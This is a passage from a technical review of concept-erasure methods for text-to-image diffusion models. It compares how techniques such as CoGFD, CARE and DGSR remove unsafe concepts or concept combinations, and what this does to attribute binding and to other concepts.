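In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing nudity from a model affects how it draws unrelated things, such as a green banana beside a brown dog. They compared 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, all edited with the aim of removing nudity. They measured erasure on 200 prompts that tend to produce nudity, and binding (whether each attribute goes to the right object) on two benchmarks of harmless prompts, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval.

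The table gives a selection of the results. The scores for colour, spatial relations and counting come from T2I-CompBench++, and those for one and two objects come from GenEval. All five scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Nudity erased | Colour | Spatial relations (2D) | Counting | One object | Two objects | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.357 | 0.117 | 0.449 | 0.925 | 0.351 | 17.87 |
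| SPM | 59.0% | 0.345 | 0.125 | 0.448 | 0.947 | 0.323 | 18.04 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.351 | 0.080 | 0.455 | 0.938 | 0.343 | 18.34 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.351 | 0.092 | 0.430 | 0.928 | 0.268 | 18.24 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 0.260 | 0.086 | 0.405 | 0.903 | 0.240 | 17.96 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.263 | 0.056 | 0.358 | 0.897 | 0.242 | 18.82 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.171 | 0.052 | 0.225 | 0.931 | 0.199 | 18.48 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 73.11 |

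On average, the 17 edited models lost 29% of the original model's score for colour, 41% for spatial relations and 23% for counting. A few models that had almost stopped working, such as EraseDiff, raise these averages, and the median losses were 15%, 31% and 5%. The original model was already poor at spatial relations, so even a large percentage loss there is a small absolute change, especially on GenEval's position test, where the original scored only 0.033.

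ACE is a clear exception to the consistent trade-off between erasure and binding that Komaei Koma and colleagues describe. In their results, it removed 99.5% of the nudity and kept the original model's average score on T2I-CompBench++, although it scored lower on spatial relations. MACE erased less than UCE and damaged binding more. The choice of method therefore seems to affect binding at least as much as how thoroughly it erases.

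AdvUnlearn's result matters most for harmful combinations. The edited model drew a single object as well as the original did, but its success rate with two objects fell from 35% to 20%. On TwoHamsters, the model could therefore appear to have decoupled harmful pairs when it had only become worse at combining anything. The benchmark's safe alignment rate could help distinguish the two.

### Removing only part of a concept

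Two recent methods try to limit the damage by removing less. Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026), in *CoreUnlearn*, start from a concept's effect on the model's prediction:

$$\Delta f=f(e_u,z)-f(e_\emptyset,z)$$

Here $e_u$ is the text embedding of the unwanted concept, $e_\emptyset$ is that of an empty prompt, and $z$ is the visual noise. A small auxiliary network splits this effect into four components, $\Delta f=\sum_j T_j$. The aim is to replace one critical component $T_k$ and leave the rest alone:

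$$f_{\text{new}}=f(e_u,z)-T_k+T_k^{\text{new}}$$

To find $T_k$, Zhao and colleagues assume that whatever identifies a concept depends on the text but not on the visual noise. They recompute $\Delta f$ twice, once with different visual noise and once with random noise added to the text embedding. During training, they swap components between these versions. If a component is unaffected by the visual noise, swapping it between two versions that differ only in that noise should leave both reconstructions unchanged. The training loss penalises any difference, which sorts the components into types.

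They then fine-tune the cross-attention weights. With $d_j$ as the change in component $j$, the objective is

$$\min\;\lambda\sum_{j\neq k}d_j-d_k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad d_k\le\eta\,\|\Delta f\|$$

This pushes the critical component away from its original value and holds the others in place. At the default $\eta=0.03$, training stops once the critical component has moved by 3% of the size of the whole effect. Another penalty keeps the prediction for an empty prompt from drifting.

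| Recognised after the edit | Original | UCE | ESD | CoreUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased object (lower is better) | 90.5% | 1.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Other objects | 90.5% | 76.8% | 83.8% | 87.8% |
| Erased style (lower is better) | 98.9% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Other styles | 98.9% | 89.5% | 94.3% | 95.6% |

CoreUnlearn had the best retention in both tests, but it was only slightly ahead of ESD on styles. Zhao and colleagues also limited every method to the empty prompt for preservation. This handicapped UCE, which normally takes a list of concepts to preserve.

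ESD preserved the other concepts far better in Zhao and colleagues' test than in SEE, where recognition of them fell to 54%. Zhao and colleagues used ten quite different kinds of object, whereas SEE includes many closely related concepts and adds attributes to most prompts. Estimates of the damage to other concepts evidently depend heavily on which concepts the tester chooses.

A nudity detector found 815 exposed body regions in the original model's pictures and 227 after CoreUnlearn. Raising $\eta$ to 0.06 reduced the count to 80, compared with 97 for UCE. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial prompts can still bring back an erased concept, and they did not test binding or attribute leakage.

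The method also has a conceptual gap because its auxiliary network never compares the unwanted concept with a related one. The critical component of "cat" could therefore still contain features that cats share with tigers.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, make this comparison explicitly. Their method, CARE, leaves the model's weights alone and changes the value vectors in cross-attention, which carry what each word adds to the picture. An earlier method, AdaVD, records the value vector $t$ of the unwanted concept and subtracts from each value its component along $t$, much as Li and colleagues did with gender directions. A gate $\delta$, which is near zero unless the value resembles $t$, controls how much it subtracts. CARE keeps the gate but subtracts the component along another direction, $d$. To find it, Upman and colleagues collect the value vectors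 of a few concepts to keep, usually six, as the rows of a matrix $B$. With $M$ as the number of rows,

$$d=\left(\tfrac1M B^{\top}B+\gamma I\right)^{-1}t$$

The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the retained concepts also use, and a smaller $\gamma$ shrinks them more.

Suppose a value has two numbers, one for general cartoon features and one for features specific to Snoopy. Snoopy is $(1,1)$ and Mickey Mouse, the only retained concept, is $(1,0)$. If the gate is fully open ($\delta=1$), AdaVD changes Mickey to $(0.5,-0.5)$, which removes half of his cartoon features. With $\gamma=0.5$, CARE's direction is proportional to $(1,3)$ and Mickey becomes $(0.9,-0.3)$. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the direction approaches $(0,1)$ and the change to Mickey approaches zero.

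Upman and colleagues prove this last property in general. In the limit, the edit leaves every combination of the retained vectors unchanged. But this exact guarantee does not cover the settings that work, because erasure failed well before the limit. When they tried to erase the actor Bruce Lee with $\gamma=0.1$, the CLIP score for his name was still about 30, close to the unedited model's 30.8. At $\gamma=0.2$ it fell to 17.2.

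The guarantee would also make it harder to erase a combination, for the same reason as with UCE's linear edit. If the vector for "child with wine" can be made by adding and subtracting retained vectors, CARE in this limit removes nothing.

At the working settings, CARE usually preserved other concepts better than AdaVD. FID here measures how far images of those concepts moved from the original model's. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy, the FID for Mickey was 4.43 with CARE and 5.72 with AdaVD. When they erased Bruce Lee, the FID for Tom Cruise was 5.89 with CARE and 13.11 with AdaVD. Better preservation sometimes came with weaker erasure. When Snoopy and Mickey were both targets, the CLIP score for Mickey, which is lower when erasure is more complete, was 22.55 with CARE and 19.93 with AdaVD.

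An appendix table complicates the result for Snoopy. When CARE erased Snoopy, Spongebob's CLIP score fell from 27.30 to 22.74, about half as far as Snoopy's own score fell, although Spongebob's FID was better than with AdaVD. The 22.74 may be an error, because Spongebob's score was a normal 27.24 when CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey together. If it is correct, erasing Snoopy did considerable damage to a neighbouring concept that FID did not detect.

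### What the usual scores miss

Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that FID and CLIP score don't reveal this sort of damage. They compared both metrics with TIFA, a benchmark of 4,081 prompts. In TIFA, a vision-language model answers 25,829 questions about the resulting pictures, such as how many objects there are or what colour they are.

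The main example is DES, which retrains the text encoder to move the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards safe ones. DES improved Stable Diffusion 1.4's FID from 17.23 to 16.23 and lowered its CLIP score slightly, from 26.5 to 25.5. But the share of TIFA questions answered correctly fell from 76.3% to 71.6% overall, and from 84.1% to 71.1% for questions about food.

There is strong evidence against relying on FID to measure damage to other concepts. In tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, AdvUnlearn changed FID by only 0.6, while the average score on T2I-CompBench++ fell by 37%. ESD's colour score fell by 27%, although its FID was almost identical to the original model's.

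CLIP score is less misleading than Yousaf and colleagues suggest. Apart from one tie, it ranks the ten models in their main comparison in the same order as TIFA. But the scores range only from 22.3 to 26.5, so a one-point loss looks trivial. Yousaf and colleagues also report that DES's CLIP score is nearly the same for every category of question, even food. This is weak evidence that CLIP score missed the decline, because they do not compare each category's score with the original model's.

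They attribute the damage to what they call semantic collapse, in which the embeddings of harmless prompts crowd together and their nearest neighbours change. They measure the crowding by the spread of $B$ embeddings $z^{(i)}$ around their mean $\bar z$:

$$S=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big\|z^{(i)}-\bar z\big\|^2$$

DES reduced the spread of the embeddings to 80% of its original value, and AdvUnlearn reduced it to 72%. With DES, the categories whose embeddings contracted most were also those whose TIFA scores fell most, with a correlation of $-0.86$ between the remaining spread and the drop in score.

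A correlation over eleven categories cannot establish the cause, but Yousaf and colleagues also ran an intervention. Their method, SAGE, adds two penalties to DES. One penalizes reducing the spread, and the other penalizes changing which prompts are similar. The spread penalty alone raised TIFA from 71.6% to 74.5%, and both together raised it to 75.4%. Average ASR rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. These results make the explanation more convincing, though the penalties might also help by keeping the encoder closer to the original. The explanation cannot account for the damage from ESD-x or UCE, which leave the text encoder unchanged.

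TIFA can also miss attribute leakage because its questions only cover what the prompt requested. If the prompt asks for a bird, a wooden bird can still count as correct. To detect the leakage, a tester has to ask whether the bird is wooden, as Saha and colleagues did.

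## Fine-tuning a model so that two concepts stop appearing together

A developer can try to erase only the combination of two concepts, such as children and wine, instead of erasing either concept. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this, Concept Graph-based high-level Feature Decoupling (CoGFD), which fine-tunes Stable Diffusion. GPT-4 first lists many ways of describing the unwanted picture. Fine-tuning then changes how the model responds to those descriptions, while keeping its response to each concept on its own nearly the same.

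### The erasing task

Nie and colleagues call the task concept combination erasing. A combination $m$ joins several concepts that the model can draw:

$$m=c_1\wedge c_2\wedge\dots\wedge c_k$$

An image theme $d$ is a category of pictures, such as "underage drinking". Many combinations of concepts can share a theme. For example, "kids drink wine" and "boys drink beer" both belong to this one. The task is to change the model's weights so that it is much less likely to generate pictures of theme $d$ but almost as capable as before of generating every other theme.

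Targeting the theme instead of one combination makes sense because users can always choose different words. Nie and colleagues give the example of a model that has unlearned "Superman" but can still draw him when a prompt asks for a man in blue tights and a red cape.

Under the definition, the model should still be able to draw other themes as well as the individual components, so it should still be able to draw an adult drinking wine. But the definition does not specify what the model should draw when someone asks for a child drinking wine. It also assumes that a picture contains either one concept or one combination, which is reasonable for a sketch of a cat but not for a family dinner where a child sits beside an adult with a glass of wine.

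### The concept logic graph

To find the combinations that share a theme, Nie and colleagues use two GPT-4 agents, a Generator and a Reviewer. The Generator receives a theme and one combination that expresses it, and builds a graph from three logical relations. Conjunction splits a combination into its components, equivalence links phrases with the same meaning, and inclusion links broader and narrower phrases. For the theme "underage drinking" and the combination "kids drink wine", the finished graph contains these entries:

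| Relation | Entries for "kids drink wine" |
|---|---|
| Conjunction ($\wedge$) | kid; drink; wine |
| Equivalence ($\equiv$) | children consume wine |
| Inclusion ($\sqsubseteq$) | child consumes alcohol; youth drinks alcoholic beverages; minor imbibes wine; juvenile consumes alcoholic drink |

The graph also expands each component. "Kid" includes toddlers and adolescents, for example, and "wine" includes red wine and rosé.

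The Reviewer checks the graph and sends corrections until it finds no more errors. In this example, the Generator wrote "youth drinks beverage", which the Reviewer changed to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages". Without the correction, fine-tuning would have discouraged pictures of teenagers drinking water. The Reviewer missed other mistakes, such as an entry that makes "wine" equivalent to "alcohol". The inclusions also run in both directions, since "toddler" is narrower than "kid", but "child consumes alcohol" is broader than "kids drink wine". These mistakes are fairly harmless because all the phrases still describe underage drinking or one of its components.

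A program then picks one of the newly found combinations at random and prompts the agents to expand it in the same way. Nie and colleagues used two rounds for harmful themes and one for combinations of an object and a painting style.

They tested each relation by leaving it out when erasing object-style combinations. CLIP score should be low for the erased combinations and high for their components. With the full graph, combinations scored 22.38 and components scored 29.75. Without conjunction, the method had no components to protect, and the components' score fell to 25.02. Without equivalence, erasure was much weaker, and combinations scored 27.72.

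CoGFD builds its graph from text alone, before any picture exists. Gong and colleagues, who also ran CoGFD on FLUX.1, criticise this because the relations between objects develop while the picture forms.

### The loss

CoGFD compares the model in training, with weights $\theta$, to a frozen copy of the original, with weights $\theta^*$. For a prompt $p$, the distance between them is

$$D(p)=\sum_{t=T-\tau}^{T}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,p,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,p,t)\big\|$$

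Here $x_t$ is the noisy image and $T$ is the noisiest step. The sum covers only the start of denoising, and $\tau$ sets how many steps to include. $D(p)$ is zero if both models predict the same noise, and it grows as their predictions for that prompt diverge.

For a combination $m$ with components $c_1,\dots,c_k$, fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,e^{-D(m)}+(1-\alpha)\,e^{\sum_i D(c_i)}$$

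The left-hand term shrinks as the response to the combination moves away from the original, while the right-hand term grows as the responses to the components move away from theirs. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose $\alpha=0.5$. Before training, the two models are identical and every distance is zero, so the loss is $0.5+0.5=1$. If training moves the combination by $D(m)=2$ and the components by a total of 0.1, the loss becomes

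$$0.5\,e^{-2}+0.5\,e^{0.1}\approx0.07+0.55=0.62$$

The gain from erasing the combination is at most $\alpha$, because the left-hand term can only fall from $\alpha$ to zero. At $D(m)=2$ it has lost 86% of its value. The penalty for harming the components grows exponentially and has no upper limit. With $\alpha=0.5$, even a perfect erasure would not offset the penalty for a total component distance above $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

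The appendix gives the value Nie and colleagues actually used, $\alpha=0.1$, which makes the loss far more protective. The same change would now give

$$0.1\,e^{-2}+0.9\,e^{0.1}\approx0.01+0.99=1.01$$

This is slightly worse than leaving the model alone. With the components still at 0.1, the combination would have to move by about 2.9 before the loss fell below 1. No erasure could justify a total component distance above about 0.105. (These distances are only illustrative, since the scale of $D$ depends on how a program adds up the differences between pixels.)

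For small changes, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal L\approx1-\alpha D(m)+(1-\alpha)\sum_i D(c_i)$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, training can therefore reduce the loss at first only through changes that move the combination more than nine times as far as all its components together. If no such change exists because the combination and its components depend on exactly the same features, the loss favours leaving the model unchanged.

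A later experiment shows why the components need this protection. In *Compositional Concepts Erasing*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026) removed objects from particular painting styles, such as cats from Van Gogh's. One of their baselines was plain gradient ascent, which pushes the model away from the unwanted pictures. It removed the object from 97.8% of pictures in the forbidden styles, but it in effect erased the object from the permitted styles too, where the object was recognisable in only 1.1% of pictures.

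Nie and colleagues fine-tune only the cross-attention layers, and their appendix does not single out particular matrices within them. The *CoGFD* in eval-learn, a software package for testing erasure methods, is an independent reimplementation that trains the query, key and value matrices. The edit can presumably affect "wine" in "a child drinking wine" differently from "wine" alone because the text encoder has already mixed information about the child into the vector for the later word, "wine".

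### Early denoising steps

CoGFD restricts the distance to early steps because the layout of a picture settles before its details, as Hertz and colleagues found when they edited attention maps. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) proposes another timing-based erasure method and also attributes global structure to earlier steps and local detail to later ones. Nie and colleagues reason that two concepts appear together when their main structures form in the same picture, and that training should therefore interfere at that stage.

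They tested this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on different ranges of steps. Generation starts at step 1,000. The table gives CLIP scores for combinations of an object and a style.

| Steps used in training | Combinations (lower is better) | Components (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| 0–250 | 30.97 | 30.24 |
| 250–500 | 31.05 | 30.09 |
| 500–750 | 29.57 | 29.90 |
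| 750–1000 | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| 900–1000 | 24.03 | 30.19 |
| 990–1000 | 23.09 | 30.05 |

Training on steps 750 to 1,000, where generation begins, lowered the score for combinations by 10.75 points and the score for components by 1.65. Training on the last 250 steps of generation lowered the two scores by 2.16 and 1.16, so it hardly erased the combination but harmed the components about 70% as much.

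Fine-tuning on only the ten noisiest steps worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on the noisiest 250, even though the image is almost entirely noise at those steps. A small change at the start of denoising can apparently redirect the rest of the process. But the network uses the same weights throughout denoising, so training on a few steps can also change its predictions at all the others.

Editing the early steps suits some harmful combinations better than others. A child holding a gun differs in overall structure from a child holding nothing, but a child holding a glass of red wine differs from one holding a glass of grape juice mainly in detail. To remove the wine, an edit to the early steps might therefore have to remove the whole glass or disturb the child. Nie and colleagues compared step ranges only on objects and styles, so their results do not settle whether this happens.

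### Retention of objects and styles

The most detailed evidence on retention comes from *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a dataset of pictures of 20 kinds of object in about 50 painting styles, with classifiers that recognise both. Nie and colleagues chose ten objects and ten styles and erased each of the 100 combinations from a fresh copy of the model. They then prompted each copy for the remaining combinations and measured how often the classifiers recognised the requested object or style.

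The CoGFD paper compares its method with UCE, ESD, SalUn, FMN (Forget-Me-Not) and CA (Concept Ablation). SalUn fine-tunes only the weights that matter most to the unwanted concept. FMN reduces the attention that the concept receives, and CA trains the model to replace the concept with one chosen by the developer.

| Method | Object recognised: same object, new style | Object recognised: both new | Style recognised: same style, new object | Style recognised: both new |
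|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| CoGFD | 93.7% | 94.6% | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 91.4% | 42.8% | 89.1% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 89.5% | 73.1% | 85.7% |
| CA | 80.9% | 86.3% | 71.8% | 87.5% |
| FMN | 69.4% | 90.1% | 89.7% | 96.1% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 80.2% | 41.1% | 83.0% |

After erasing a combination of object and style, such as a cat in sketch style, CoGFD drew the same object recognisably in 93.7% of pictures in other styles, compared with 47.5% for ESD. When asked for other objects in the same style, it produced a recognisable style in 92.2% of pictures, compared with 42.8% for SalUn.

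CoGFD's lead over the best rival in each column is much smaller, at 2.1 points over SalUn on shared objects and 2.6 over FMN on shared styles. But SalUn does badly on styles and FMN does badly on objects, which suggests that each blocks the combination mainly by damaging one component. CoGFD is the only method in the table that keeps both scores above 90%.

This is encouraging because the loss does not directly protect these partly overlapping combinations. It preserves the responses to "cat" and "sketch style" as separate prompts, yet the model could still draw a cat in watercolour or a dog in sketch style. For underage drinking, the loss protects "kid", "drink" and "wine", but does not directly protect the equivalent combinations, an adult drinking wine or a child drinking juice.

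The baselines' figures are less certain, because two of the same methods did far worse in *UnlearnCanvas*'s own test of erasing object-style combinations. After UCE, only 5.7% of prompts for the same object in other styles succeeded, and 4.5% of prompts for the same style with other objects. For ESD, the figures were 14.7% and 4.9%. Nie and colleagues used the benchmark's code for their baselines, so the gap is probably due to different settings, perhaps including which concepts each experimenter asked UCE to preserve. Their lower estimate of the damage favours the baselines, but a gap this large makes it hard to say how much better CoGFD is.

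Nie and colleagues also measured separation by saving the model at many points during fine-tuning and calculating the correlation between the CLIP scores for the combination and for its components. CoGFD had the lowest correlation, at 0.82, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for the other methods they tested. They take this as evidence that CoGFD has disentangled the combination, but correlation does not measure how far the components' scores fall. If the components lost exactly one point for every ten that the combination lost, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though that would be a good result. The sizes of the two falls, 10.75 and 1.65 points, are better evidence.

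General image quality changed little. On 30,000 captions of everyday scenes, FID rose from 14.55 to 14.91, compared with 15.21 for ESD and 15.73 for UCE, and CLIP score fell from 30.90 to 30.74. The experiments with AdvUnlearn showed that binding can be considerably damaged even when these scores change only slightly, and Nie and colleagues did not measure binding separately.

### HarmfulCmb

Nie and colleagues built HarmfulCmb to test whether erasing one combination also blocks others with the same theme. Five of its ten themes are minors drinking, smoking, driving, working and using weapons. The other five are drink-driving, weapons in schools, smoking during pregnancy, Muslims with pork and Muslims drinking alcohol.

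Each theme has 100 prompts. GPT-4 wrote candidates, Stable Diffusion generated pictures from them, and people kept the prompts whose pictures matched the theme. One prompt per theme, such as "child drinking wine", is for fine-tuning and the other 99 are for testing. Nie and colleagues generated five pictures for each test prompt, or 495 per theme, and people judged whether each picture expressed the theme. CoGFD produced fewer harmful pictures than all five baselines in every theme.

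This is good evidence that the complete method works better than erasing a single phrase. It is much weaker evidence that the loss itself is responsible, because CoGFD was trained on all the phrases in its graph, while the baselines were trained on only one combination. A baseline trained to erase "child drinking wine" would not necessarily block "underage teen with a cocktail". A fairer comparison would train every method on the same list of phrases.

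GPT-4 also wrote the graph and the test prompts, so they probably resemble each other more than they resemble what users would type. For example, the graph for underage drinking contains "minor imbibes wine", and the test prompts include "minor sipping alcohol at a party".

Some of the themes are also questionable. One test prompt under "Muslim and pork" is "Muslim teenager curious about pork dishes", which is hard to call harmful. Another describes police catching a woman driving drunk, a scene that could appear in a road-safety campaign. A model that refused to draw either would score well. Zhang and colleagues criticise the dataset for covering too few concepts, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge they need to add more themes.

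### What takes the combination's place

The judges on HarmfulCmb checked only whether the theme appeared, so a smear of colour would pass just as a child with a glass of juice would. The difference matters to anyone using the model, but the loss does not specify which to produce.

In the earlier one-pixel example for CoInD, "child" scored 3, and "child with wine" scored 4 if the words acted independently. CoGFD keeps the scores for "child" and "wine" fixed and moves the score for "child with wine" away from 4. A score of 3 would mean that "wine" has no effect beside "child", which is what decoupling requires, while a score of 5 would mean that "wine" has twice its usual effect. Both changes are the same size, so they give the same loss.

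After fine-tuning with CoGFD, the effect of "wine" depends on whether the prompt also names a child. Any method that blocks a combination of concepts must create this kind of dependence between them.

The starting point doesn't determine the direction of change either. Before training, the tuned and frozen models are identical, and a small change in the weights moves the prediction for the combination about as far as the opposite change does. The direction depends on small chance effects and on which changes harm the components least.

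The fine-tuned model could respond to "a child drinking wine" in at least three ways. It could leave out one concept, for example by drawing a child without wine. It could draw both but not the drinking, with the wine on a table and the child playing nearby. Or it could produce a degraded picture with no recognisable child or wine. A low CLIP score could result from any of the three.

The object-style experiment required something close to the worst of these. Nie and colleagues continued fine-tuning until the classifiers recognised neither the object nor the style in pictures for the erased prompt. A user who asked for a sketch of a cat would have received a picture with no recognisable cat or sketch style, although losing either one would have been enough to block the combination. The researchers applied this stopping rule to every method to make the comparison fair, so it doesn't prove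 that CoGFD always removes both components. But the good retention figures come from models that produced neither component when given the erased prompt.

Results for ESD also suggest that moving away from a concept without naming a substitute tends to degrade the picture. *UnlearnCanvas* reports that after ESD erased an object, the pictures had no clearly identifiable object and looked like waves or trees, whichever object had been erased. SalUn, which replaces the unwanted concept with a randomly chosen one, kept some object outlines and more of the requested style. CoGFD's loss specifies only a distance, without even the direction away from the concept that ESD's loss provides.

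Some evidence also suggests that the fine-tuned model drops components. When Zhang and colleagues applied CoGFD to SDXL, the share of pictures containing both components fell from 81.3% to 69.6%, while the share of those pictures that their evaluator rated safe rose only from 6.2% to 11.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from pictures that lacked at least one component, and little from pictures that showed both in a harmless relation. These figures do not show whether the model kept one component or lost both, but a tester could find out by counting pictures with only the child, only the wine, and neither.

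### Choosing the replacement

A developer could avoid this uncertainty by specifying the replacement. Zhao and colleagues describe the usual objective for concept erasure, which trains the model to respond to the unwanted prompt as the original model responds to a chosen anchor. For a child drinking wine, the anchor could be "a child", and the loss would include

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z,\text{child drinking wine})-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z,\text{child})\big\|^2$$

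together with terms that preserve "child", "wine" and "adult drinking wine". This asks the model to leave out the wine only for children. The developer would have to choose an anchor for every combination in the graph, although the graph's list of components would help. I think this is a better objective than an unspecified move away from the original, but Nie and colleagues did not compare the two.

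eval-learn's version of CoGFD does name a replacement, which makes it a rather different method from the published one. It trains the model to respond to the unwanted combination as the original responds to an empty prompt. A perfect result would therefore contain neither the child nor the wine, except by chance. Another term in its loss makes the combination's effect on the noise prediction less similar to the effects of its components. Anyone who uses this software to evaluate CoGFD should keep the difference in mind.

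Xiao and colleagues' own method, Domain Manifold Unlearning, at least decides which component to lose. It removes the object and leaves the style. For each picture $x$, the method takes a feature vector from the middle of the U-Net and scales it to length 1, giving $f(x)$. It also keeps a running average of the features for the object in permitted styles, scaled in the same way to give $\mu$. The loss for a picture is

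$$\mathcal L_u(x)=\begin{cases}-\mu^{\top}f(x)&\text{object in a permitted style}\\[2pt] \mu^{\top}f(x)&\text{object in a forbidden style}\end{cases}$$

Minimising this quantity pulls permitted pictures of cats towards the average cat and pushes forbidden ones away from that average. The usual diffusion loss, applied to permitted pictures and to other objects, preserves the rest of what the model can generate.

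With six forbidden styles for each object, Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed to draw the object in 87.1% of pictures in those styles. It still drew the object in 89.4% of pictures in permitted styles, and other objects in 85.6%. On SDXL, the three figures were 100%, 98.1% and 89.8%. When Xiao and colleagues left out the pull towards the average, success in permitted styles on Stable Diffusion 1.5 dropped from 89.4% to 38.2%. Their method therefore depends on explicitly protecting the permitted combinations, whereas CoGFD relies on protecting the components. The two methods have not been compared directly, since Xiao and colleagues did not include CoGFD among their baselines.

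Domain Manifold Unlearning still does not specify what should appear where the cat would have been. It also needs pictures of the object in both permitted and forbidden styles, which would be a serious obstacle for some harmful themes. A style covers the whole picture, while a child and a glass of wine are separate objects joined by an action. To use the method on underage drinking, a developer would have to treat "with a child" as a forbidden style for wine, and the model would then learn to leave wine out of harmless family dinners too.

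## Changing attention while the picture is being made

CoGFD and Domain Manifold Unlearning change a model's weights once, before the model is used. Other methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the model generates a picture, usually in the attention layers or in the text vectors that feed them. These methods can check the prompt, and even the unfinished picture, before changing anything. This should suit harmful combinations, since they need to suppress "wine" only when the picture also contains a child.

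Most of these methods suppress a word everywhere, which amounts to lowering its attention logits by an amount that depends only on that word. To suppress a word only in relation to another, a method has to lower its logits by an amount that also depends on the other word.

### Suppressing a word everywhere

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, use a second, negative prompt that names what should not appear. Their method computes attention features for both prompts and subtracts only the part of the negative features that is orthogonal to the positive ones, meaning it shares no direction with them. This preserves whatever the two prompts have in common. If a user asks for a child with wine and the negative prompt is "wine", the method might therefore preserve some of the wine.

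*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) edits the prompt itself. The method links words whose text vectors are similar and spreads a score from the target through these links. The eight highest-scoring words join the target in a cluster, which for "bear" includes "grizzly" and "panda". The method then deletes every word in the prompt that lies close enough to the cluster, and the model generates the image from the remaining words.

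After GrOCE erased Snoopy, the CLIP score for "Snoopy" fell from 28.63 to 16.92, and the FID for Mickey Mouse, Spongebob and Pikachu was exactly 0. The zeros, which Han and colleagues present as perfect preservation, follow from the design, because a prompt with no word near "Snoopy" stays the same and so produces the same picture. They do not show how GrOCE handles a prompt that names both Snoopy and Mickey. The clustering step still matters, since without it the FID for other concepts rose to 426.74.

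Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, target patterns of attention instead of words. They fit a simple classifier to attention maps from labelled safe and unsafe examples. This gives a set of weights $W$ for each attention head, one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel. At each denoising step, their program looks for modified attention $\varphi$ that makes this sum small:

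$$E_{\text{coh}}(\varphi)+\lambda\sum_{\text{heads}}\langle\varphi,W\rangle+\frac1\eta D(\varphi\,\|\,\Phi)$$

$E_{\text{coh}}$ is the distance from a safe reference supplied by the base model, the middle term measures how much attention falls on unsafe patterns, and $D$ is the distance from the original attention $\Phi$. The program then runs the network again with the modified attention.

The middle term is a weighted sum, so its gradient is $W$ whatever else is in the picture. Because the term pushes against each pattern in the same direction in every picture, this method is closer to suppressing a concept everywhere than to suppressing a relation.

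The test was hard because it used FLUX.1 with an add-on trained to produce explicit images. On I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a nudity detector flagged 56.3% of images before the intervention and 39.6% after it, compared with 47.2% for the best competing method. A vision-language model classified 8.1% of the images as unsafe before and 1.7% after. Both measures show that the method helps, but their rates of unsafe images differ so much that neither is a reliable estimate of the remaining risk. CLIP score rose slightly, from 30.52 to 30.82.

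### Finding relations in an unfinished picture

Dynamic Graph Semantic Recomposition (DGSR), from Gong and colleagues, comes closest to suppressing a relation. It keeps FLUX.1 frozen and adds a network, about 0.02% of the model's size, that scores how dangerous the relation between each pair of words is in the current picture.

DGSR begins by grouping the prompt's tokens into spans, such as "another person". Words like "a" and "with" get no span of their own, although they stay in the prompt. At each image position $p$, the program averages the keys of the tokens in span $i$ and compares the result with the position's query. A softmax over the spans turns these scores, $Z_{p,i}$, into weights $A_{p,i}$. Dividing each weight by the span's total over the whole image gives the span's distribution:

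$$P_{p,i}=\frac{A_{p,i}}{\sum_q A_{q,i}}$$

The spans become the nodes of a graph. The edge between two spans depends on how far apart their distributions lie, measured by the Wasserstein distance $d_{ij}$. The edge's weight is

$$w_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}/0.1}$$

with the picture's width and height both set to 1. If two words act on small spots a tenth of the picture's width apart, the weight is 0.37. At three tenths it is 0.05. A measure of overlap would score both pairs as zero, since the spots do not overlap in either case. When Gong and colleagues replaced the Wasserstein distance with cosine similarity or two other measures, the average ASR for violence rose from 45.3% to between 48.6% and 50.1%.

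A knife is near a hand in a kitchen as well as in an attack, so closeness alone doesn't indicate harm. DGSR therefore passes the graph to a graph neural network, which updates each node and edge using its neighbours. Each node starts with its span's text features, the features of the image region where the span acts, and three statistics about the span's attention. After two rounds of updates, the network gives every ordered pair of spans a suppression score $R_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The score for "knife" and "hold" can then depend on whether the picture also contains a frightened person or a loaf of bread.

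DGSR changes attention only if the average of the top 10% of scores reaches a threshold, which is 0.45 for FLUX.1. For example, five spans form 20 ordered pairs, so DGSR averages the top two scores. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, the average is 0.65 and DGSR intervenes. In a test on FLUX.1, DGSR never intervened on benign samples, but it also didn't intervene on 6.8% of unsafe ones. On Wan2.2, a video model, it intervened on every unsafe sample and on 12.6% of benign ones.

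### Lowering the weights

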